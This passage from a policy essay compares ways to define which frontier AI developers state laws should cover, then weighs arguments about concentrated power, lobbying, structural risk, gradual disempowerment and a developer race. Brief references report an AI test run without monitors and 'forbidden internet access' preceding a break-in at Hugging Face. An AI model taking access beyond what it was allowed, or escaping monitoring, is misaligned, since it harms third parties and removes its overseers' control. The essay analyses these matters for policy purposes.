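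HB 1709 is an easy use-based bill to criticise, however, because it aimed to prevent discrimination, which requires looking at many ordinary decisions. Texas went on to pass a much narrower law. A use-based rule written to prevent catastrophes could be limited to a few settings, such as control of the power grid or the synthesis of DNA. It would burden few people, and it would still apply if the AI came from a developer too small for any other rule to cover. The point about training is harder to answer, since a rule about use does not apply until somebody uses the model.

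### A line at one billion dollars

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for an alternative. It defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The research that counts is work on models that are trained on large and varied data and meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that the wording is only an illustration, and that a legislature could choose a different sum or count only spending on computation.

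No evidence shows that a developer becomes dangerous at $1 billion, or that a model does at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The definition is also imprecise, because a company that uses the same engineers and chips for chatbots and advertising would have some choice in how to divide the cost between them.

A spending threshold leaves fewer borderline cases than a threshold based on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten US companies at the frontier in 2025, and most companies that use AI spend far less on developing it. A single developer may have models of every size, so any threshold based on models will divide its work. Companies also change more slowly than models do, and a legislator with no technical training can understand a budget.

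The spending threshold could still miss a dangerous developer that spends less, and the authors say they do not have a very good answer for a world with many such developers.

### What California, New York and Illinois chose

Three states have passed laws for frontier developers, and none of these laws covers developers based on spending alone (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

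All three apply to a *frontier developer*, which is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample, this definition depends on a fact about a model. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which settles one of the disputes described above, but excludes inference compute. The heavier duties fall on a *large frontier developer*, which, together with its affiliates, must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the New York law doesn't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them. HB 1709 would have covered many of these companies.

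Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a *safety framework*, which explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do when they find them. The framework must cover security, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Most of the differences between the laws concern enforcement.

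| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Registration of large developers** | None | Every two years | Every year |
| **Yearly independent audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Whistleblower protection in the act** | Yes | No | Yes |
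| **Maximum fine per violation** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The fines for breaking these main duties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report a safety incident, but the laws set no fine for failing to do so. For a large developer, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

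All three laws combine model-based and developer-based rules. A developer is covered because of its model, the developer's revenue determines how much the law requires, and most of the requirements concern how the organisation behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this design a sensible intermediate step. It covers insider threats and internal governance, which they think a law about models would miss.

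However, the laws still depend partly on the model. A developer's safety framework only has to cover its *frontier models*, and the duty to report incidents is also limited to them. If a large developer released a small reasoning model like o1-mini today, the law would cover the company, but most of the company's duties wouldn't apply to that model. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. Its whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff who report a catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

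Legislators narrowed SB 53 to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to act on them.

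That last change weakens the defence of compute thresholds as filters that officials can update. Unlike the European Commission, officials in the three states can only suggest a new threshold, because none of the laws expressly lets them adopt one. Changing a spending threshold would also take a vote, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need changing less often.

New York's law changed in a similar direction. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The final text has no such bar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law.

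John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. He argues that required transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws make a company's voluntary promises binding, but punishing a developer for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. A company that commits to stop training when a certain test fails risks a fine. It can avoid almost all of that risk by committing instead to "consider appropriate measures". A developer may also rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

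The revenue threshold creates another gap. Safe Superintelligence, which a former OpenAI chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model above the compute threshold, the states would treat it as a small frontier developer. It would have to publish little more than a description of its model, and only if it released one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion in a year. For catastrophic risk, spending is a better measure than revenue because a company can build something dangerous without having customers.

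### When a law requires both tests

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is a blueprint for a federal law that would cover a developer only if it has trained or started training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP *and* has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

With 2024 chips, the two conditions cover nearly the same models. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 70 million hours of chip time, which at $2 an hour costs roughly $140 million. As computation gets cheaper, more developers will be able to pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for less than $100 million, and the spending condition will exempt them. This answers the complaint that a fixed compute threshold covers more small companies over time. But because a developer has to meet both conditions, the spending condition can't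 extend the rules to models below the compute threshold.

ARI accepts that computation is an imperfect proxy. The regulator it proposes would review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. The duties would also apply to models that a developer uses only internally, so they would cover testing like OpenAI's in July if the models were large enough.

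A law could instead cover developers that meet *either* condition, an option that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention but don't develop. It would then apply both to a company that spends billions on small models and to one that trains a very large model cheaply. It would also cover more companies, some of them harmless, but if the basic duties are as light as those in the three states, covering a harmless company does much less harm than missing a dangerous one.

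### How a size threshold worked in banking

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedent is finance. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank fails, so the law regulates the bank itself and gives larger banks more duties. By contrast, US regulators approve drugs individually, which makes sense because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a bank account than a pill, because its safety depends on what the developer keeps doing.

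The banking precedent includes a prominent failure. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets to meet stricter standards. These included stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession, and minimum holdings of cash and easily sold assets. Smaller banks complained about the cost, and in 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the threshold. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed put most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets in its lightest category for large banks.

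Silicon Valley Bank then tripled in size, from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later, still almost $40 billion below the size at which Congress had made strict treatment automatic. Many of its customers were technology start-ups, and about 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank. The government then protected all its depositors, including the uninsured ones, arguing that the failure threatened the whole financial system.

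The Federal Reserve's review, led by vice chair Michael Barr, came out that April. The first cause it listed was the failure of the bank's managers to manage basic risks. Supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming, and when they found problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The review also cited the lighter rules that followed the 2018 law and a change in policy that had made supervisors less assertive. It estimated that under the older rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17 percent short by February 2023. But Barr did not claim that stricter rules would have saved the bank. Supporters of the 2018 law replied that supervisors already had the power to act and hadn't used it.

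This record counts against relying on size alone. The bank was fragile because so many similar customers could leave at once, and its total assets didn't show that. Similarly, an AI developer's budget doesn't show whether the company monitors its agents or protects its training methods. Regulators can use size to decide which companies to examine, but someone still has to examine them and insist on changes.

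The Fed's rules were also slow to apply to growing banks. The Fed categorised banks by their average size over the previous four quarters and then gave them time to adjust, so Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced its first Fed stress test until 2024. AI developers can grow faster than banks, but the state laws use the previous year's revenue, which could cause the same delay. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would apply sooner because it includes planned spending.

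Ball and Ramakrishnan count simplicity as an advantage of spending thresholds, but a simple number is also easy to lobby against. Congress multiplied the banking threshold by five, and California did the same to its revenue threshold before SB 53 passed. Silicon Valley Bank, like every US bank, still had supervisors and basic safety rules while it was below the threshold. An AI developer below all the state thresholds has no comparable regulator, so a threshold set too high would leave a larger gap in oversight in AI than it did in banking.

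### Splitting a company to stay small

A developer could also try to avoid a size threshold by splitting into smaller companies. If the law applies at $1 billion in research spending, a company that spends $1.8 billion might create two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that other areas of law have long dealt with such tricks.

Courts can "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owners when the owners have abused that separation. Bankruptcy courts can sometimes pool the assets and debts of related companies. In labour law, several companies may count as one employer if they share ownership, management and operations. Banking law treats an owner with 25 percent of a bank's voting shares as controlling the bank.

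These doctrines differ in how useful they are for preventing a catastrophe. Courts pierce the veil reluctantly, and usually after somebody has suffered a loss. A rule that treats the whole corporate group as one works in advance, because the company knows from the beginning that splitting won't help it avoid regulation. The three states apply such a rule to revenue, counting it across all companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording has no equivalent, so a legislature that adopted it would need to add one. Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that crude evasion would be obvious, since a regulator would have only a handful of companies to watch.

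Less obvious ways to avoid the rules would be harder to stop. Christa Bouwman and colleagues found in 2018 that US banks just below the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds changed how they grew and priced their loans. Staying below a threshold this way is legal. If the law counted only an AI developer's own research, the developer might do the same by buying finished data or research from outside firms instead of producing it. A rule based on control also doesn't cover a cloud company that pays for a developer's research and supplies its chips but has no power over its decisions.

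The state laws have a similar weakness in how they count computation. They add up revenue across a corporate group but have no such rule for training computation. One affiliate could do a model's initial training and another the reinforcement learning. Both stages count towards the model's total, but California and New York define a developer partly by the computation that "the person has used", so each affiliate might claim to be below the threshold. New York and Illinois define a person to include a group "acting in concert", which should defeat that claim. California's SB 53 has no such definition, so the state's attorney general would have to rely on the older doctrines.

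## The case for confronting the most powerful institutions

Opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act weakened both laws. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at the University of Cambridge, argues that a few militaries, technology companies and fossil fuel companies create most of the man-made risk of catastrophe and use their power to escape correction. If he is right, that explains such episodes, and better rules for these organisations will keep failing until somebody reduces their power.

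### Kemp's argument

Kemp made the case in "Agents of Doom", a 2021 essay for the BBC, and developed it in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). As quoted by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where he works, the essay traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to "secretive, unchecked, power".

The case starts from the fact that few organisations have the means to cause a global catastrophe. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own almost nine in ten of the warheads. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) reports that, by national totals, ten emitters account for more than three-quarters of all greenhouse gas emissions to date. Training a frontier AI model takes so much money and computing power that only a handful of companies can do it.

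These organisations keep most of the gains from what they do, while everyone shares the danger. That is an externality, and the textbook remedy is for a government to tax the harm or forbid it. Kemp doubts that governments will manage this, because the organisations know the most about the danger, can hide it, and have enough money and influence to block the remedy.

Kemp's best evidence comes from the fossil fuel industry. Several large companies suppressed their own climate research. The industry paid scientists to cast doubt on the evidence for global warming and set up fake community groups. From the 1980s, Exxon worked through an international trade association to discredit the science and stop climate policy. He says even the idea that "we are all to blame" was partly a strategy by ExxonMobil and others to shift responsibility to consumers.

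*Goliath's Curse* adds an argument from history. Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which one group dominates the rest through its ability to use violence. He collected data on about 300 states from the last 5,000 years. Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame* that signs of growing inequality, such as bigger houses and richer graves for the elite, came before decline in almost every case. Kemp argues that elites compete for status and wealth until the society is too divided to cope with a drought or an invasion. The Maya city of Caracol got through one drought with few signs of trouble but entered a lasting crisis during a similar one, when it was unequal and at war. Kemp also thinks that steep hierarchies promote narcissistic, manipulative and callous people, so replacing one leader with another won't help much.

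The oil companies' record supports Kemp better than the history of states does. Many states became very unequal and still lasted for centuries, so inequality alone doesn't predict when one will fall. Even if it did, that would show only that concentrated power makes a society worse at surviving shocks, not that powerful organisations cause them.

### What Kemp would do

Kemp wants randomly chosen citizens to make the most dangerous decisions. They would hear from non-partisan experts and deliberate before voting, as jurors do. One of his examples is Ireland, where an assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended legalising it. Voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

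He would also make companies and states pay for the environmental and social damage they cause. He would cap personal wealth at $10 million because he expects rich people would otherwise rig democratic decisions. He wants voters to elect leaders who will get rid of nuclear weapons, technology monopolies and fossil fuels. In an interview in *History is best told as a story of organized crime* (Parr, 2025), he adds that people shouldn't work for big technology companies, arms manufacturers or the fossil fuel industry.

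To show what juries could do, Kemp imagines one deciding whether to carry out the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Kemp says that 100 randomly chosen Americans would "almost certainly" have refused. That is doubtful, because Hans Bethe and other physicists had calculated that ignition was practically impossible, and the experts would have told the jurors so. In a Gallup poll a month after the test, 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. They hadn't deliberated, and they knew that the test had gone safely, but the result gives little reason to think that a wartime jury would have stopped the project.

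Kemp's other example is more convincing. He asks what a citizens' jury overseeing the fossil fuel companies would have done when the companies discovered how much harm their products would cause. Jurors with no profits to protect would have had little reason to let the companies suppress the research. Juries may therefore help most when an organisation is hiding something from the public, and least when the public shares the organisation's aims.

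Reviewers have accepted Kemp's diagnosis more readily than his proposals. The Irish Times' *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a review of the book, calls the proposals "far too vague", and Resilience's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) says that Kemp doesn't identify the path to take. For AI, somebody would have to decide which choices go to a jury. A frontier developer makes thousands of decisions during a training run. In July the critical one was to run a test without monitors, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have treated it as a decision about catastrophic risk.

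### People who want a catastrophe

The philosopher Émile Torres drew attention to a different set of actors. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) argued that researchers had studied how dangerous technologies might cause a catastrophe but had neglected the people who might use them, through "error or terror". Torres's work on terror looks for people who would press a button that killed everyone, such as members of apocalyptic cults or extremists who think the Earth would be better off without humans. A later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes between their aims, since someone who wants to destroy civilisation or start an apocalyptic war may not want humanity to die out.

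Hardly anyone who runs a large company or a military would choose to press a doomsday button. Kemp argues that they endanger everyone anyway, in pursuit of profit or security. Torres's idea of error also covers harm that no one intends. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres (2016) imagined 500 people with access to a doomsday button, each of whom had a 1 percent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. If the accidents are independent, the chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 percent, so catastrophe is almost certain even though no one wants it.

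Torres used this example to warn about technologies that become widely available. But a few careless organisations can be as dangerous as many careful people. If five organisations each have a 1 percent chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 5 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, it rises to about 67 percent. A policy can reduce the risk by limiting how many actors are able to cause a catastrophe or by making each of them less likely to cause one. Kemp mostly wants the second, and he would pursue it by changing who is in charge.

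### How many steps an attack takes

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, then at the University of Oxford, compared strong and weak actors in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). They modelled a biological attack as a chain in which the attacker has to complete every step. The steps might include choosing a pathogen, producing it and spreading it without detection.

The model assumes that actors' power follows a power law, which means that there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. It also assumes that an actor's chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply as power increases and levels off near one. If *p* is the chance of completing one step, the chance of completing *n* independent steps is *p<sup>n</sup>*. For *N* similar actors who all try,

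expected number of successful attacks = N × p<sup>n</sup>

Suppose that 10,000 small groups each have a 10 percent chance of completing each step of an attack, and ten governments each have a 90 percent chance. If the attack takes six steps, the formula gives 0.01 expected successes for the small groups and about 5.3 for the governments. The governments' total is more than 500 times higher, even though the small groups outnumber them a thousand to one. If the attack takes only three steps, the small groups have 10 expected successes and the governments have about 7.

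Sandberg and Nelson also found that a powerful actor is the likely culprit when an attack takes many steps, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does most to limit who can succeed. Their model therefore supports Kemp only while attacks remain complicated. An AI system could greatly change who can succeed if it got a small group past the hardest step, but explaining the easy steps would make little difference.

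The model also covers the ability to cause a catastrophe more fully than the willingness to do so. A government that could start a pandemic usually has strong reasons not to, because the disease would kill its own citizens. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, argues that if the technology spread, most of the risk would come from the many poorly resourced groups that would be motivated to use it. It recommends making such weapons harder to obtain, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

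Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons and have killed few people with them. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, describes "a history of hype" about the threat, though he also thinks the future could be much worse. The forum post attributes this record mainly to the attackers' lack of technology. If so, the record offers little reassurance about a world where AI supplies that technology.

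Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue in Time that AI safety work focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organised terrorist groups. If they are right, companies are putting most of their effort into stopping the attackers who are least likely to complete the many steps an attack requires. That makes sense as preparation for a time when AI reduces the number of steps, but it gives today's more capable attackers less scrutiny.

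### Whom experts hold responsible for AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

For nearly every risk, the median expert rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable. The experts gave the affected public only minimal to moderate responsibility for addressing most of the risks. They considered developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies highly or primarily responsible. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable group and gave them comparatively little responsibility.

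These answers support the part of Kemp's argument about private gains and public harms. Saeri and colleagues similarly conclude that a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while society gets most of the benefit.

The experts also saw concentrated power as a danger in itself. They estimated an 18 percent chance that AI-driven concentration of power would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 with no new safeguards, and an 11 percent chance with practical, cost-effective ones. For competition between developers, the estimates were 17 percent and 7 percent. The experts apparently expect such safeguards to do less about concentrated power than about competition, which is roughly what Kemp would predict.

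The probabilities deserve caution. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and some had volunteered, so they were probably more worried than other experts. The answers about responsibility depend less on forecasting skill.

The experts expect governments to be one of the main checks on AI developers, but Kemp counts their militaries, which AI laws often exempt, among the worst offenders. Saeri and colleagues also see a danger that the two groups the experts rely on most could fail together, because developers under competitive pressure have a reason to push for weaker rules.

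### Concentration and blame

An organisation can control a danger without being to blame for it. The Delphi study's responsibility scores don't separate control from blame, because the study defined responsibility as a mixture of an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act and its contribution to the harm. A developer could score highly simply because nobody else can fix its models.

An organisation is normally to blame for a harm only if it knew about the harm and had a reasonable alternative. An oil company that buried its own climate research is easier to blame than one that sold fuel to willing customers before anyone understood its effect on the climate, even if their emissions were equal. Kemp's figures show that emissions are concentrated, but the case for blaming the largest emitters depends on the evidence of concealment and obstruction.

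That evidence is mixed for AI companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Exxon did nothing comparable. But the companies know much more than outsiders about particular dangers. For example, an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Some companies have also loosened their own safety promises.

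Blame may not matter for deciding whom to regulate. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, whether or not they are at fault. By that reasoning, the concentration of AI development alone justifies imposing duties on frontier developers, but Kemp's proposal to curtail their political power needs more support. A government should draw on developers' knowledge and give them clear obligations if they are mostly honest but under pressure, and keep them well away from drafting the rules if they behave as Exxon did.

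### Spreading control without spreading the technology

Breaking up concentrated power might put dangerous technology in more hands. Suppose one developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, and a court splits it into five companies that each keep its models and practices. The total risk rises to almost 10 percent, and the five companies also have to compete with one another.

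Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would disperse power differently, by spreading superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) more quickly. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the policy statements of five large AI companies, reports that he wants a "balance of power that favors individuals". Wide access could prevent a monopoly. But Sandberg and Nelson's model implies that it would also make weak actors the main danger if superintelligence removed the hardest steps in a biological attack.

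Kemp's juries would give more people a say over a technology without giving them the technology itself, which could stay in a guarded laboratory or never be built. The objection that spreading power puts dangerous technology in more hands therefore has little force against juries. It has much more force against ending technology monopolies, which Kemp also wants, unless the successor companies face strict limits on what they may build. Kemp has also argued that not developing some technologies would have wider benefits, and that slower AI development would mean less surveillance and disinformation.

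Keeping AI in a few hands is also risky, because whoever controls it could use it to dominate everyone else. The experts in the Delphi study ranked concentration of power among the five most severe risks, close to weapons and cyberattacks. That is a reason to give several organisations a say over the same closely guarded system, which neither a break-up nor a private monopoly would do.

### What AI companies spend on politics

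OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million to lobby the US federal government in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million.

Election spending has been larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave as a private donor, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. The fund raised $125 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

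These sums show how much the donors care about the outcome, but not whether they got what they wanted. A better test is whether a company's private requests appear in a law. In a 2022 document, OpenAI told European officials that they shouldn't treat a general-purpose system like GPT-3 as inherently "high risk", a label that carries heavy duties. The journalist Billy Perrigo obtained the document the following year, when Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. Perrigo found that several changes OpenAI had asked for were in the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. OpenAI's influence had limits, since the final Act added separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including its own.

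This is the kind of influence Kemp describes, although the AI industry is more divided than his account of the fossil fuel companies suggests. Anthropic and Brockman have funded opposing sides. A legislator who wants stricter rules can find a rich ally among the companies to be regulated, which makes it harder for the industry to block a law outright. This split also means that companies' money may shape both the law and the opposition to it.

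### The rules that companies propose

In summer 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single US-led body to set standards and restrict access to models that were too dangerous.

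The companies' fuller policy statements, which Pielemeier and colleagues compared in November, differ over how much power that body should have.

| | Who checks the developer | Power to stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | A new federal agency, plus independent assessors chosen partly by random assignment | The agency could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Federal law should override them only if it is at least as strict |
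| **Google** | An industry-funded body under government supervision, plus yearly audits | No general power to block, because developers would certify their own models | No explicit position |
| **OpenAI** | The government's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, plus independent audits | Not addressed | A bridge to a later national standard |

Meta rejects review before release and argues that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. It would instead give the government technical staff and partly trained models while training continues.

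Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often ask for regulation because it keeps competitors out. Google's proposal raises the more familiar worry that the rules will be too lenient. The industry would fund the regulator, and auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own process, so a developer with a weak process could pass.

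Anthropic's proposal is harder to explain as a request for gentle treatment, because the new agency could block Anthropic's own models. Stigler's argument could still apply, since a company that already spends heavily on safety tests would lose less from a strict standard than a rival starting from nothing. But a strict standard would also be the right policy if the danger is as great as Anthropic says. A legislator can't tell from the company's motives whether the standard is good policy, and would do better to ask what it requires and whether a capable newcomer could meet it.

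There is good evidence that regulation can entrench large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 percent. The market also became more concentrated, with Google gaining share. The law applied to small suppliers as well as large ones, and websites seem to have preferred to keep the large ones.

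The three state AI laws are less likely to have this effect, because they cover only developers of very large models and reserve the heaviest duties for those with high revenue. A start-up can grow a long way before the laws affect it. Licences would be a bigger obstacle for newcomers. In 2023 Microsoft proposed that a new regulator license both the most capable models and the data centres used to train them, so a newcomer would have needed permission to compete. Someone who mainly fears the spread of dangerous tools might accept that, since a few licensed developers are easier to watch, but in Kemp's view it would make the underlying problem worse.

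### Why companies say they must help

The companies can reasonably defend their role by arguing that nobody can write sensible rules for a technology without the people who understand it. Officials need to know how developers count training computation, what agents do in internal tests and which safeguards work. Much of this knowledge exists only inside a few companies. A law written without it could demand a useless test, or set a threshold that misses a model like o1-mini.

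That defence justifies asking developers for information, but not letting them choose the rules. Governments needed the oil companies' climate research but would have been better off without the companies' advice on what to do about it. Similarly, a legislature can require AI developers to hand over test results and answer questions in public, and leave the drafting to people with no financial stake.

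Officials then need enough expertise to recognise a misleading answer. OpenAI's proposal to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could help, though it leaves open whether the centre could stop a release. A government without its own experts has to take the companies' word for what is dangerous and what is feasible, even if it excludes their lobbyists from policymaking.

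## The case for changing the competition between actors

Kemp's juries would put different people in charge of dangerous decisions. That helps only if they would choose differently, which some researchers doubt. These researchers would rather change what competitors stand to gain by taking risks.

### Structural risk

Most writers once divided the dangers of AI into misuse, in which someone intends harm, and accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, such as a criminal's attack or an engineer's mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for adding a third category, structural risk, which comes from the situation decision-makers are in. For example, a technology might make a contest look winner-takes-all, or make a defensive move look like preparation for an attack.

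Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies travelled by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government that mobilised had to do it quickly and completely. On one interpretation, this helped to turn a crisis into a general war, although nobody misused the railways and they worked as intended. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk basically unchanged.

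Their main AI example supports that last claim less well. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but engineers had disabled them. The engineers feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Hiring more engineers would not have removed the pressure that led them to take the risk. But a single manager who insisted on keeping the emergency brakes enabled might have saved the pedestrian's life.

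Calling a risk "structural" can also excuse actors who are at fault. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. A company can be at fault even when it is under real pressure, so easing the pressure is no substitute for holding it responsible.

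### Gradual disempowerment

Competition could also cause harm gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it or any single breakthrough. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will fall behind one that doesn't, and a state that gets its revenue from AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each decision makes sense for the company or state that makes it, but leaves people with less influence over later decisions.

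*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one path in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Fining one company or banning one model would not stop this. Because no single event marks the loss of control, much of the response has to come later in the process, through decisions about where to use AI and how to meet people's needs.

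Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds that harms such as unemployment, disinformation and concentrated wealth could worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately focuses on how things might go wrong.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this family of scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people's position gets worse. A country with mass unemployment and failing institutions might struggle to keep building data centres, and voters might rebel long before they lost the power to do so. The argument for gradual disempowerment is strongest if people lose influence before they notice, which is hard to test because the early stages would look like ordinary automation. A race to build one very powerful system is easier to analyse.

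### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are close to finishing such a system, and each must choose whether to be careful or hasty. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the winner gains 100 unless its system causes a disaster, in which case both developers lose 200. The probability of disaster is 2 percent if the winner was careful and 10 percent if it was hasty. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a careful developer beats a hasty one only 10 percent of the time.

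If both take care, each can expect

0.5 × 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 200 = 45

The first part is the chance of winning safely times the prize, and the second is the expected loss from a disaster. If both hurry, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 25.

If only one developer hurries, it wins 90 percent of the time, so the chance of disaster is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2 percent. This lowers each developer's expected payoff by 18.4, leaving the hasty developer with 81 − 18.4 = 62.6 and the careful one with 9.8 − 18.4 = −8.6.

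| A developer's expected payoff | If its rival takes care | If its rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **It takes care** | 45 | −8.6 |
| **It hurries** | 62.6 | 25 |

Hurrying gives a developer a better expected result in both columns, by 17.6 against a careful rival and by 33.6 against a hasty one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers hurry and expect 25 each, although if both were careful they could expect 45 each with a fifth of the danger.

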